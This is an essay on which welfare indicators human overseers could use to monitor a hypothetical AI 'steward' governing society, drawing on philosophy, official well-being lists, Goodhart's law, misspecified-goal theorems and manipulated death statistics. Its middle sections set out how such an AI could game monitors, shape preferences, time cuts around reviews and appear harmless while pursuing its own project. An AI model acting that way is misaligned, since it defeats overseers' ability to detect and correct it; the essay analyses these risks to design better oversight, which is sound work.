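- bodily health, including food and shelter
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachments
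- practical reason, or forming and examining one's own idea of a good life
- affiliation with others, on terms of equal dignity
- living with concern for animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

| Item | Parfit's examples | Finnis | Griffin | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Absent | Part of life | A component of human existence | Yes |
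| Enjoyment | Not a good by itself | Not a basic good | Yes | Being able to have pleasant experiences |
| Religion | Absent | Yes | Absent | Freedom to practise it |
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes, as understanding | Being able to think and learn |

A steward AI that discouraged worship without forbidding it would damage religion, which Finnis counts as a basic good. Griffin could object only if the discouragement harmed something else, such as people's relationships. Griffin would count a cheerful population as better off in one respect, while Finnis would ask what the people were enjoying.

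Philosophers' lists of what is good for people include knowledge more consistently than health, so overseers could not find the best warning indicators just by picking the items every philosopher names. Parfit also counts being manipulated among the things that are bad for people. If he is right, preference shaping can harm people even when the steward gives them excellent clinics, and death records would not show that harm.

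### Sen's objection to a fixed list

Sen has used health and education as measures of progress for decades, but he declines to say which capabilities matter most. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argues that people assess capabilities for different purposes, from measuring poverty to defining human rights, and need public discussion to choose and weigh the relevant ones each time. He objects to a "fixed and final" list for every purpose because it could not change as people came to understand the capabilities better.

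Nussbaum replies that freedoms conflict and that some are bad. A husband's freedom to have sex with his wife without her consent limits her freedom, so anyone who promotes freedom has to say which freedoms count. How much people would pay for a freedom doesn't show how important it is. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without helmets while many citizens would pay little to vote, yet Nussbaum considers voting a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet trivial. She reports that Sen answered in a 2001 public discussion that freedom is good in itself but, like male strength, can be used badly. She objects that some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust by definition.

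Nussbaum argues that leaving the whole list to each nation lets the adapted preferences that Sen has always warned about shape it. This argument is strong when a steward AI may have shaped the nation's discussion. But if philosophers fixed the list in advance, it could contain mistakes that nobody could correct in light of later experience.

The two positions are closer when the list is used for an alarm than when it is used for a theory of justice. Sen objects to using one list for all purposes, and an alarm has a single purpose. Citizens could debate its list before the steward takes office, though that would not settle who may change it later. Sen also argues, in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, that such a debate cannot be impartial if it stops at a nation's borders. Including foreigners would also help overseers, because the steward is less likely to have shaped what foreigners want.

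### Arbitrary items, cold goods and foreign ideals

Critics complain that an objective list looks arbitrary because nothing seems to explain why play belongs on it and fame does not. Hedonists also have to justify their one item, but a longer list needs more justification. Nussbaum argues that a life worthy of human dignity requires her ten capabilities. This gives the list a common basis but doesn't settle what goes on it, since two people who value dignity can disagree about whether it requires contact with nature. She accepts that people may dispute individual items. Overseers would get more false alarms if an item were wrongly included, and would not be watching for some errors if one were wrongly left out.

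Peter Railton objected in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for someone must connect with what he would find compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. Otherwise, our conception of his good would be "intolerably alienated". It seems odd to tell a woman who is bored by opera, and would stay bored however much she learned about it, that her evenings at the opera are making her life better.

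Railton's condition concerns what a person would care about if she were rational and aware. A villager who has stopped caring about medicine is therefore no counterexample to the value of health if she would care again once she understood what had happened to her. The objection is stronger against items such as beauty or religion, which some well-informed people do not care about.

Parfit offers a partial answer to objections of this kind. Perhaps neither knowledge without any desire for it nor pleasure in worthless things has much value, but a person benefits when she has something worth having and strongly wants it. A simple way to write this is:

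value = G × W

Suppose a good thing benefits a person only to the extent that she both has it and wants it. A villager sings in a choir and loves it. The AI that governs her village then makes her indifferent to music. The choir no longer has any value to her, but the number of choirs stays the same. When the AI later closes the choir, the number falls, although she loses nothing further.

On Parfit's combined view, objective indicators can be late to show a loss of welfare, and good readings do not show that people benefit from what they have. Bad readings still matter, because people cannot benefit from a good they lack. The view therefore fits the weak claim for objective indicators better than the strong one.

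Other critics think any such list imposes one culture's ideals. Nussbaum replies that she states the items abstractly so that each country can specify them for itself. Germany, for example, may restrict speech more than the United States does. She offers the list for political purposes only, so that people of different religions can accept it for their own reasons. She also separates justifying the list from enforcing it, and would allow sanctions or force only in response to very grave crimes.

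Her distinction between enabling people to do things and pushing them to do them also helps here. The Amish think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can support everyone's right to vote. Overseers would find this distinction hard to keep, because most statistics record what people do. Low turnout in an Amish district would look the same as in a district where people were afraid to vote. In a similar example from Sen, two people eat equally little, one because he is fasting and the other because he has no food. Overseers can therefore treat a low reading only as a reason to ask whether people could have done otherwise.

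### Official lists in current use

Governments and engineers have drawn up working lists without settling these disputes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, divides present well-being into eleven areas, including income, housing, health, safety and social connections, and adds four kinds of resources for future well-being. In 2020 the engineers' association IEEE published standard 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how an AI system affects well-being. It covers twelve areas, including life satisfaction, emotions, health, work, culture and government. Developers who follow it assemble a set of indicators, collect data and revise their system in response.

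The newest list is in *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the UN Secretary-General appointed in May 2025. The report proposes 31 indicators to complement gross domestic product, close to half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It names the OECD's work among its models.

| List | Purpose | Items that do not rest on attitudes | Items that rest on attitudes or feelings |
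|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Comparing countries | Household income, life expectancy, homicides | Life satisfaction, feeling safe, feeling one has a say in government |
| IEEE 7010 | Assessing an AI system's effects | Health, education and income data | Life satisfaction, emotions |
| UN expert group | Tracking national progress | Conflict deaths, low-birthweight babies, safe drinking water | Life satisfaction, loneliness, trust in other people |

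Seven of the UN group's 31 indicators depend on feelings or attitudes. The four not in the table are whether people feel discriminated against, feel safe walking after dark, were satisfied with a public service, and have confidence in the civil service. A steward that made people more trusting could improve several of these indicators without doing anything else for them.

Some of the other 24 indicators are less independent of people's preferences than they look. The group's measure of labour underutilisation includes people who have a job but want more hours, and people who want work but aren't looking for it. If a steward persuaded them to stop wanting more work, the measure would improve without anyone working more. Healthy life expectancy uses disability weights to subtract time spent in poor health, so overseers would be safer using ordinary life expectancy.

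The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP defends including both objective and subjective indicators because perceptions often differ from objective measures. The difference would matter to a steward's overseers for another reason. If life satisfaction rises along with low birthweight and early deaths, preference shaping is one possible explanation. Overseers should therefore keep some measures of attitudes, but read them beside the objective ones instead of averaging the two.

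The group could not agree on a single headline figure. One option would start from household income, adjust it for inequality and reduce it further where a country did badly on health or the environment, using weights based on people's preferences. In a society under a steward AI, those weights would make the figure depend on preferences the AI had shaped. According to the United Nations (2026), governments and others consulted over the summer also disagreed, with some wanting no headline number, some a few and some a single index. Talks towards a General Assembly resolution were due to continue in November.

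The UN group considered more than philosophers' arguments and people's preferences when it chose its indicators. It favoured indicators that many countries already publish, and many participants in its consultations warned against politically sensitive ones. The group also acknowledges that numbers cannot meaningfully capture some violations, such as torture and forced disappearance, and wants other safeguards against them. A government AI that tortured a few hundred dissidents might not noticeably change any of the 31 indicators.

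The figures also arrive late. In early 2026 the latest data were from 2021 for healthy life expectancy, 2020 for low birthweight and 2014 for biodiversity. A steward could make a serious error and have several years to win people over before the figures revealed it. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) describe a similar mismatch for ordinary AI products, since well-being changes slowly while developers optimise their systems quickly. They add that people's lives are so complicated that designers struggle to attribute a change in well-being to a particular system. They want AI systems to optimise for well-being, which would make the indicators targets, but overseers who only monitored the indicators would have the same difficulty.

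### The case for a minimal list

An alarm needs only conditions that nearly every theory of welfare counts as bad, not a complete account of what makes life good. Early death, serious disease and hunger are the best candidates. Hedonists and desire theorists each have reasons to count illness and early death as losses, and hunger too, since starving people suffer and can do very little of what they want. Objective list theories also count early death as bad, because a child who dies at two will never gain knowledge, make friends or have children of her own. Parfit could count her death as a great loss without including health among his examples.

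Rawls used a related idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he looked for "primary goods", such as liberty and income, that a rational person would want whatever else she wanted. The minimal list is narrower because some people reject wealth for religious reasons, whereas very few want their children to go hungry.

The agreement concerns losses, and it has exceptions. Nussbaum's first capability is to live a life of normal length, but she makes an exception for a life so reduced that it is not worth living. Parfit would choose fifty excellent years over a life of any length that was barely worth living. A steward that kept people alive for 110 dull years would therefore pass a test for early death without serving them well. Overseers should use the minimal list only as a warning when things get worse.

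Someone also has to define "early". The UN group includes a measure called potential years of life lost, which counts the years between each death and a cut-off age. With a cut-off of 75, the calculation is:

years lost = Σ dₐ × (75 − a), for ages a below 75

Here dₐ is the number of people who die at age a. If 100 babies die at birth, the total is 7,500 years, the same as if 500 people die at 60. Deaths after 75 add nothing. A steward that stopped all medical treatment for people over 75 would leave this measure unchanged, so overseers would also have to track death rates in this age group. The group wants statisticians to review the cut-off as people live longer.

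Disease is harder to define, because people disagree about whether conditions such as deafness make a life worse. Overseers could list only conditions that kill or cause severe pain. For hunger, they could weigh and measure children without asking whether the children or their parents feel deprived.

### Critch on health at many scales

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a more ambitious case for health. He fears that, even if people keep control of the first very capable AI systems, companies will gradually automate the economy until it no longer serves humans. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept this willingly, even if it leads to human extinction. He therefore wants to strengthen industries that serve humans rather than machines, and he favours health care, where he has founded a company.

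One of his reasons is that health is meaningful at many scales, including cells, organs, people, families, communities, businesses, countries and perhaps civilisations. He thinks healthy things at each scale sustain themselves, live in harmony with others and have boundaries that are flexible but work. He hopes AI will eventually help researchers turn these ideas into precise technical definitions. If they succeeded, a steward's overseers could use one concept to look for damage to bodies, families and institutions.

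In the comments, one reader objected that health in this general sense applies to machines too. A factory run entirely by robots could sustain itself, cooperate with its suppliers and have working boundaries. The definition would then give no reason to favour humans, though Critch meant it to. Commenters also called the balance between industries serving humans and industries serving AI suspiciously abstract, predicted that a flaw would appear once someone worked out the details, and complained that the post does not make a full case for its plan.

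The health of a whole can also conflict with the health of its parts. A healthy body constantly kills some of its own cells, and a business may thrive while it injures its workers. If overseers accepted "the health of society" as an indicator, the steward could argue by the same reasoning that some citizens' deaths had improved it.

Defining health broadly also removes the agreement that made it attractive for a minimal list. The World Health Organization defines health as "complete physical, mental, and social wellbeing", which van der Maden and colleagues cite as one of many competing accounts of well-being. Under that definition, almost every dispute about the good life becomes a dispute about health. Critch's idea may suggest where else to look for harm, but bodily health is the better warning sign because a doctor can check it in one person at a time.

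### Errors that a short list misses

A list limited to early death, disease and hunger covers Nussbaum's first two capabilities and a little of the third. A steward could neglect schools, music and friendship for years before any indicator on that list changed. Vasanti's abusive marriage would probably not have changed any of them either. The UN list could do better because it includes the share of women whose partner has been violent towards them in the past year. Vasanti might well have answered truthfully if a surveyor had asked her about this.

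Longer lists produce more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each indicator has a 3% chance of a false alarm in a given year, independently of the others. A list of three then gives at least one false alarm in about 9% of years (1 − 0.97³), and a list of 31 in about 61%. Suppose also that the short list catches 30% of serious errors and the long one 80%, and that a fifth of stewards have such an error.

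| | 3 indicators | 31 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught among 200 bad stewards | 60 | 160 |
| False alarms among 800 good stewards | 70 | 489 |
| Chance of error after an alarm | 46% | 25% |
| Chance of error after silence | 16% | 11% |

Real indicators overlap, and no one knows how many errors either list would catch. But the example shows why one threshold for everything would work badly. The long list would trigger an inquiry into most good stewards every year, and people would soon stop taking alarms seriously, while the short list would miss 140 of the 200 bad stewards.

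Overseers could instead sort the indicators into two levels. A large rise in infant deaths would automatically open a full inquiry, whatever the public thought of it. A fall in reading scores or a rise in violence against women would first lead to a smaller investigation, such as a visit to the region or a repeat survey, and to a full inquiry if the finding held up. The second level would depend more on the overseers' own values, since they would have to care enough about reading or violence to pay for the smaller investigation.

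## What happens when the steward optimises around the indicators

Once overseers have chosen indicators and thresholds, the steward AI can take both into account. The proposal uses the indicators as monitors, so nobody rewards the steward for good readings. But if a bad reading can lead to an inquiry and then to the steward's replacement, a steward that plans ahead has a reason to keep the readings good, whatever else it pursues. The monitor then works much like a target, so Goodhart's law may still apply.

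### Four ways for an indicator to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause such failures, often in combination.

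In regressional Goodhart, anyone who selects for a high reading also selects for error. The simplest model is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal and M the measure. Suppose overseers compare a hundred districts by their gains in infant survival and copy the policy of the district with the largest gain. That district probably had both a good policy and a lucky year. If true gains and luck are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the best estimate of the true gain is half the measured one. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart to beat, since overseers can allow for luck with Bayes' rule. The harm depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a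 weak law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that long-tailed errors, where very large ones are not especially rare, make harm more likely.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure moves far outside the range in which people learned what it meant. In villages where many children are underweight, a rise in their average weight means they are eating better. A statistician who had seen only such villages might conclude that health always improves with weight. But if the steward kept raising the children's weight, they would eventually become obese, and each extra kilogram would harm them. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as especially scary because it often comes with little or no warning.

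In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Villages with high vaccination rates usually have working clinics, so overseers might use the rate as a sign of access to general medical care. If they then press the steward to raise the rate, it could send a vaccination van to each village once a year. Children would be safer from measles, but a high rate would no longer show that anyone could see a doctor. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

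Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the people using the measure. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday, so a steward could cut spending on care for two-year-olds without raising the rate. It could also exploit the overseers' decisions if they extend to the whole country any trial policy after which child deaths fall. The steward could get the policies that suit its own purposes extended by testing them in districts where child deaths are already falling. Human officials have gamed health figures too, but a steward might predict its overseers' methods much better. Manheim and Garrabrant add that an adversarial agent can deliberately cause regressional, extremal and causal failures.

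### Goods that the goal leaves out

While Goodhart's law concerns the things people measure, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines what happens to the things they leave out. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. She cannot list them all, so she gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Each attribute k also has a lowest possible value bₖ.

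Their first theorem says that if the robot's optimisation settles on some final state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the goal does not mention.

Suppose the robot's goal includes health and income but not freedom, and some freedom remains in the final state. The robot could reduce freedom slightly and use the resources this releases to improve health. Its score would rise, so the final state was not the best one for its goal. The same argument applies until freedom reaches its minimum.

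Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no amount can fall below zero, a system that pursues only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their calculations, the designer's utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the system pursues.

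A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, however low, the set of states that are at least that good and possible with the available resources must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or lowers utility below that level. If this condition holds and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push utility below any given level.

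These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, every attribute uses resources and more of each is always better, so trade-offs are unavoidable. The goal stays fixed, and the robot eventually gets the best possible score. A real government's policies often affect several goods at once. A steward that pursued healthy babies would probably have to feed their mothers too, even if its goal did not mention mothers. The more goods a goal lists, the harder it should be to neglect unlisted goods without harming a listed one. But this protection weakens as a steward gets better at providing one good without the others.

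The theorem does not predict which goods a goal will leave out. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expects them to be the ones that are hard to measure. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well, but it needs a score that arrives quickly. It can therefore learn to win someone's vote much more easily than it can learn to help her decide whom to vote for. He also contrasts raising people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well, and reducing reported crime with preventing it. He fears that optimisation for easily measured goals will gradually replace people's own reasoning about the future they want in determining where society goes.

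### When pursuing a partial goal makes things worse

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. In one of Neth's examples, utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, because there was less beauty to lose. The compactness condition is too weak because it holds in both cases, and so does not settle whether people end up worse off than they began. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest value, and a partial goal can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things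 can get.

Neth's preferred condition, Actual Balance, compares the final state with the present one. It holds if some good that the robot's partial goal omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today. A robot that fully optimises the partial goal must then leave people worse off than it found them. Whether freedom meets this condition depends on a person's values. Someone who thinks no amount of health and income could make up for losing all freedom should expect a steward that pursues only those two goods to make things worse, but someone who would rather be a rich servant than a poor citizen might disagree.

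The theorem concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the harm appears. Neth points out that a partial goal can improve things for a while, so overseers might see years of real progress first. He cites some experimental support from Gao and colleagues, who trained AI systems on a simplified reward and found that true performance rose and then fell.

A goal can also include everything people value but weight it badly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study goals that rise with every attribute people value. A state is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that such a goal can lead a powerful optimiser to roughly the worst efficient state by people's own standards. For instance, a steward might value freedom but give up all of it for a small gain in income. The proof shows that goals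 this badly weighted exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

Cross and colleagues also show how a small error can pass a test. An agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do, but gives its highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. Testers who tolerate disagreement on one setting in four would approve this agent.

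Measures of well-being may also have the wrong weights. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, discusses survey questions about life satisfaction in a passage cut from a published paper on well-being as a goal of government. An earlier study by some of the same economists found that people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that the surveys give too little weight to what people buy. A government that maximised reported satisfaction might then spend too little on income support, and satisfaction would become a worse measure of well-being. The economists judge the right weights by people's own preferences, but those preferences would be a poor standard once a steward had shaped them.

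### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any rise in its score is a real gain, but this is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The second is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that would currently benefit them most for the resources used. This guarantees improvement up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because even a short run could destroy something valuable for a trivial gain. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

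Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and how much each one mattered, and if they could, they would hardly need a partial goal. Neth also considers a more modest rule called "chill optimization", under which people stop the AI once they notice things getting worse, so they need to know only whether life is improving or deteriorating. Even that may be difficult to tell, because harm can take years to appear or come from an unrelated cause such as a natural disaster. The AI must also let people switch it off.

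Preference shaping weakens both forms of revision. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person's utility function, U, never changes, so she still cares about whatever she has lost when she revises the goal. If a steward had led the villagers to stop caring about freedom, they would not add it to the goal or think life was worse without it. They could use objective indicators to tell when to stop, but only if the loss affected something the indicators measured.

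### Floors and the steward's calculation

Overseers could set a floor for each indicator and open an inquiry if the reading falls below it, rather than giving the steward the indicators as goals. In an invented example, a steward AI divides 12 units of resources among health, income, freedom and a project of its own that benefits nobody else. Before it took office, people had 4 units each of health, income and freedom. The steward values only its project, but it respects any floors that the overseers enforce.

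| Floors | Health | Income | Freedom | Steward's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 on health and income | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 on health and income | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 on health and income | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 on health and income, 2 on freedom | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The floors of 4 on health and income help a great deal, because people keep eight units that the project would otherwise have taken. But an overseer who watches only those two goods misses the loss of freedom, because the readings are the same as before the steward took office. Raising the two floors takes resources away from the project but does nothing for freedom, even when the project gets nothing.

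In practice the goods would overlap. If hospitals stay safe because patients dare to complain, keeping health at 4 might require at least one unit of freedom. The steward would then provide 4, 4 and 1, and keep 3 for itself. The health floor would protect that unit of freedom, which nobody had thought to measure, until the steward found another way to keep hospitals safe.

Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests using a measure as a minimum instead of something to maximise, since this can reduce the pressure behind Goodhart's law. But he also describes how airlines responded to a cap on crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, which may have left some more overworked than before. A steward could treat a minimum the same way. If health stood at 6 when the steward took office, a minimum of 4 would let the steward take two units for its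 project without setting off an alarm.

A floor also needs someone to enforce it. Suppose that if the steward breaches any floor, an inquiry ends its project with probability q, and otherwise nothing happens. If the steward respects the floors of 4 on health and income, it keeps 4 units for certain. If it ignores them, it keeps 12(1 − q) units on average, which is more than 4 whenever q is below two thirds. Overseers who act on half of all breaches would therefore not deter the steward, because it could expect 6 units from ignoring the floors. If they act on nine breaches in ten, it could expect only 1.2, so it would respect the floors.

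An indicator can serve as a check only if bad readings lead to correction. But if they reliably do, a capable steward can treat the indicator as a constraint and plan around it, so the alarm may never sound. People would still benefit from the floors, but the overseers would learn almost nothing about the steward's values from good readings. In the earlier Bayesian example, if serious errors never trigger the alarm, the probability of error after silence is slightly higher than it was at the start.

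The dilemma applies less to a steward that cannot foresee an alarm or does not treat correction as a loss. Such a steward might close clinics by mistake, and overseers would see the error in the death rate. But overseers who replace every steward that sets off an alarm will tend to keep both those that govern well and those that are good at managing their readings. Christiano describes the same danger in training. If people give more influence to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence.

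### More indicators, hidden indicators and revised ones

Adding indicators is probably the most dependable response to a steward that predicts well. Manheim notes that a measure covering only part of a goal shifts effort away from the rest. If schools are judged only on reading and arithmetic, for example, even a crude count of hours spent on art can help keep art on the timetable. In the illustration, a floor on freedom works the same way, even if the steward knows about it, as long as the readings are honest and someone enforces the floor. But Manheim also warns that designers find it harder to see how people might game a complicated set of measures. A longer list also still leaves out whatever nobody can measure, and those goods become the easiest for the steward to neglect.

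Unannounced indicators are more fragile. A steward that did not know whether the overseers were measuring loneliness would have some reason not to let it increase. But Manheim expects secrecy to become less effective as people see what gets rewarded, and people can often infer a measure from the data it requires. A steward that ran the hospitals and the post would soon notice a new questionnaire. Even without seeing one, it might work out the measure by predicting what people like its overseers would want to know.

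A steward would find random inspections harder to predict than inspections chosen by people. Suppose overseers can measure ten goods but can inspect only one a year, which they pick by lottery. A steward that neglected a single good would have a 10% chance of discovery each year and about a 65% chance over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it neglected all ten, the first inspection would reveal it. Even a steward that knew every detail of the scheme could not predict which good would be inspected next. The scheme works only if the steward cannot control the lottery or repair the damage before the inspectors arrive. It also requires the overseers to have already listed the ten goods.

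Regular revision could in principle add the missing goods. Manheim recommends scheduled reviews because measures tend to go wrong as behaviour changes. A review held while freedom was falling from 4 to 3 might set a floor for freedom before it reached zero. But a steward that knew the date of the review could delay its cuts until afterwards, or first persuade people that the missing freedom was unimportant. Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst abuses, but he thinks the system will eventually become too complex for them to correct without automated help, which will itself pursue something easy to measure. He adds that there may never be a clear point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. The overseers would therefore do better to set some floors before the steward takes office and make it easier for later reviews to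 add floors than to remove them.

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard an AI optimises. One such design, the quantilizer, chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a steward ranks 1,000 policies and the top-scoring one is disastrous. A maximiser would choose it, while a quantilizer that picked from the top 10% would do so one time in a hundred. But a government makes many decisions, and after a hundred similar ones the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. The design would also do little to protect freedom if most of the top 100 policies neglected it.

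## How death and health statistics have been manipulated

In four well-studied cases, officials or doctors stood to gain from a lower death rate, and outsiders found reasons to doubt the figures, or to doubt that a better figure meant better care. These cases matter because floors and alarms depend on honestly reported data, and deaths seem the hardest data to fake, since a death leaves a body, a family and usually a certificate.

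### Infant deaths in Cuba

Cuba is a poor country, but for decades its government reported infant mortality close to that of rich countries. The official rate for 2004 was 5.79 deaths per thousand live births, compared with an average of 5.06 in a group of European countries. Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017) argue in *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health* that Cuba's true rate was probably nearer 9 or 10.

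Their evidence is the pattern of deaths just before and just after birth. A late foetal death is the death, before or during birth, of a foetus weighing at least 500 grams, and an early neonatal death is the death of a baby in its first week. Infant mortality includes early neonatal deaths but not late foetal deaths, so a doctor who records a baby that lived for an hour as stillborn lowers the infant mortality rate.

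Late foetal and early neonatal deaths have many causes in common, so the two rates tend to rise and fall together. For each early neonatal death, the European countries recorded between 1.04 late foetal deaths (Denmark) and 3.03 (Spain). Cuba recorded about 6.1. Its ratio was above 4 in every year from 1996 to 2012, so an error in one year's data is unlikely to explain the difference.

To correct the rate, Gonzalez and Gilleskie assume that Cuba reported the right total but divided it wrongly. If D is the total and r is the true number of late foetal deaths for each early neonatal death, then:

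early neonatal deaths = D / (1 + r)

Cuba reported 1,675 late foetal deaths and 271 early neonatal deaths, a total of 1,946. If the ratio of late foetal to early neonatal deaths had matched Spain's, about 483 of these would have been babies who died in their first week. Adding the 465 who died later in their first year gives 948 infant deaths, or 7.45 per 1,000 live births. Gonzalez and Gilleskie also predicted Cuba's ratio from conditions such as its rate of low birth weight. The predicted ratio was about 1.37, which gives an infant mortality rate of 10.11.

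Cuban doctors have an incentive to manipulate health statistics because they face penalties for missing targets for health outcomes, according to a 2018 article by Berdine, Geloso and Powell quoted in Econlib's *About that Cuban Life Expectancy*. The article estimates that correcting the misrecorded deaths would lower men's life expectancy by 0.22 to 0.55 years. If doctors had also pressured women into 5% of Cuba's abortions to protect the figures, the total reduction would be 1.46 to 1.79 years, and Cuba would drop from first place in Latin America and the Caribbean to third or fourth. The 5% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real share.

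A later editorial by Geloso, Berdine and Powell, *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes*, adds that doctors have confined pregnant women to maternity homes against their will when they feared that a woman's behaviour might make them miss their target. This can actually save babies, but it takes away the women's freedom, which infant mortality does not measure.

Gonzalez and Gilleskie acknowledge that the ratio of foetal to newborn deaths cannot show who reclassified the deaths or why. Honest hospitals also classify these deaths differently. *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death* compared groups of hospitals, 31 in all, in one state. The share of these deaths recorded as foetal ranged from 52% to 78% across the groups. If every hospital had classified deaths as the group at one end of that range did, the state's infant mortality rate would have been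 7.5 or 10.6 per 1,000 live births, depending on the end, instead of 8.95. But even the hospitals at the top of the range recorded only about 3.5 foetal deaths for each newborn death.

Screening may explain part of the gap. According to *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries*, over 99% of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the foetal heart, and many end the pregnancy if it shows a serious defect. Some of those babies would have died in their first week, so screening raises the ratio without anyone falsifying records. But to explain the whole gap with Spain, screening would have to have prevented about 280 early neonatal deaths in 2004, which is more than Cuba reported in total.

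Most of the remaining dispute is about how much the manipulation matters. *The virtues of repression* (2018), a reply to the 2018 article, points out that Cuba's health figures are excellent by global standards even after the corrections, and Geloso and colleagues largely agree. It is less clear whether the government deserves the credit. *The Cuban Revolution and Infant Mortality* (Bologna Pavlik and Geloso, 2018) estimates that infant mortality rose in the regime's first years, relative to what would otherwise have happened, and later returned only partway to its earlier trend. Other estimates by the same method show a large and lasting fall.

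*US Sanctions and the Sharp Rise in Infant Mortality in Cuba* (Main, Sammut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuba's official infant mortality rate rose from 4.0 per 1,000 live births in 2018 to 9.9 in 2025. The rate more than doubled even though doctors had probably been understating it for years. If hospitals conceal the same share of deaths every year, the reported level is too low but the percentage change is correct, so overseers can still learn from a biased series.

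### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004, the Chinese government began to set "death ceilings" for each province, which were limits on accidental deaths of various kinds. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling were less likely to be promoted. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, with provinces often reporting totals just below it and seldom just above.

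Suppose 20 reports, from various provinces and years, fall within a few deaths of the ceiling. Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so about ten should fall on each side. If 18 are below the ceiling and two above, luck is a poor explanation, because 20 tosses of a fair coin give 18 or more heads only about once in 5,000 attempts.

Fisman and Wang call the sharp break in reported deaths at the limit suggestive of manipulation, which seems about right. An official who saw the limit approaching in November might have genuinely lowered the total by closing a dangerous mine. But no safety measure can control the exact number of deaths, so real precautions should make reports thin out gradually near the limit.

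The program may have saved lives as well. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials incentives for safety, though better concealment could explain some of that fall. A province with few deaths one year tended to get a lower ceiling the next, so officials had a reason to report extra deaths to keep the ceiling high. Fisman and Wang found no sign that they did.

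The break at the ceiling is a poor measure of how many deaths officials hid in total. A province that hid three deaths to get just under the limit would add to the break, but one that hid three hundred and reported a total far below the limit would not.

### Mid Staffordshire's mortality ratio

At Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, the death figures gave a correct warning while the trust was meeting other official targets. The Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio compares the deaths in a hospital with the number that statisticians would expect from its mix of patients:

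ratio = 100 × actual deaths / expected deaths

Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* reports that the trust's mortality ratio averaged 125 between 2003 and 2006, meaning about 25% more patients died than at a similar hospital. In 2007, a monitoring unit run by the company Dr Foster alerted the regulator, the Healthcare Commission. The trust's board at first blamed coding errors (mistakes in how clerks had recorded patients' conditions). Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013) describes a long argument among managers, the regulator and Dr Foster about whether the ratio reflected poor data or poor care.

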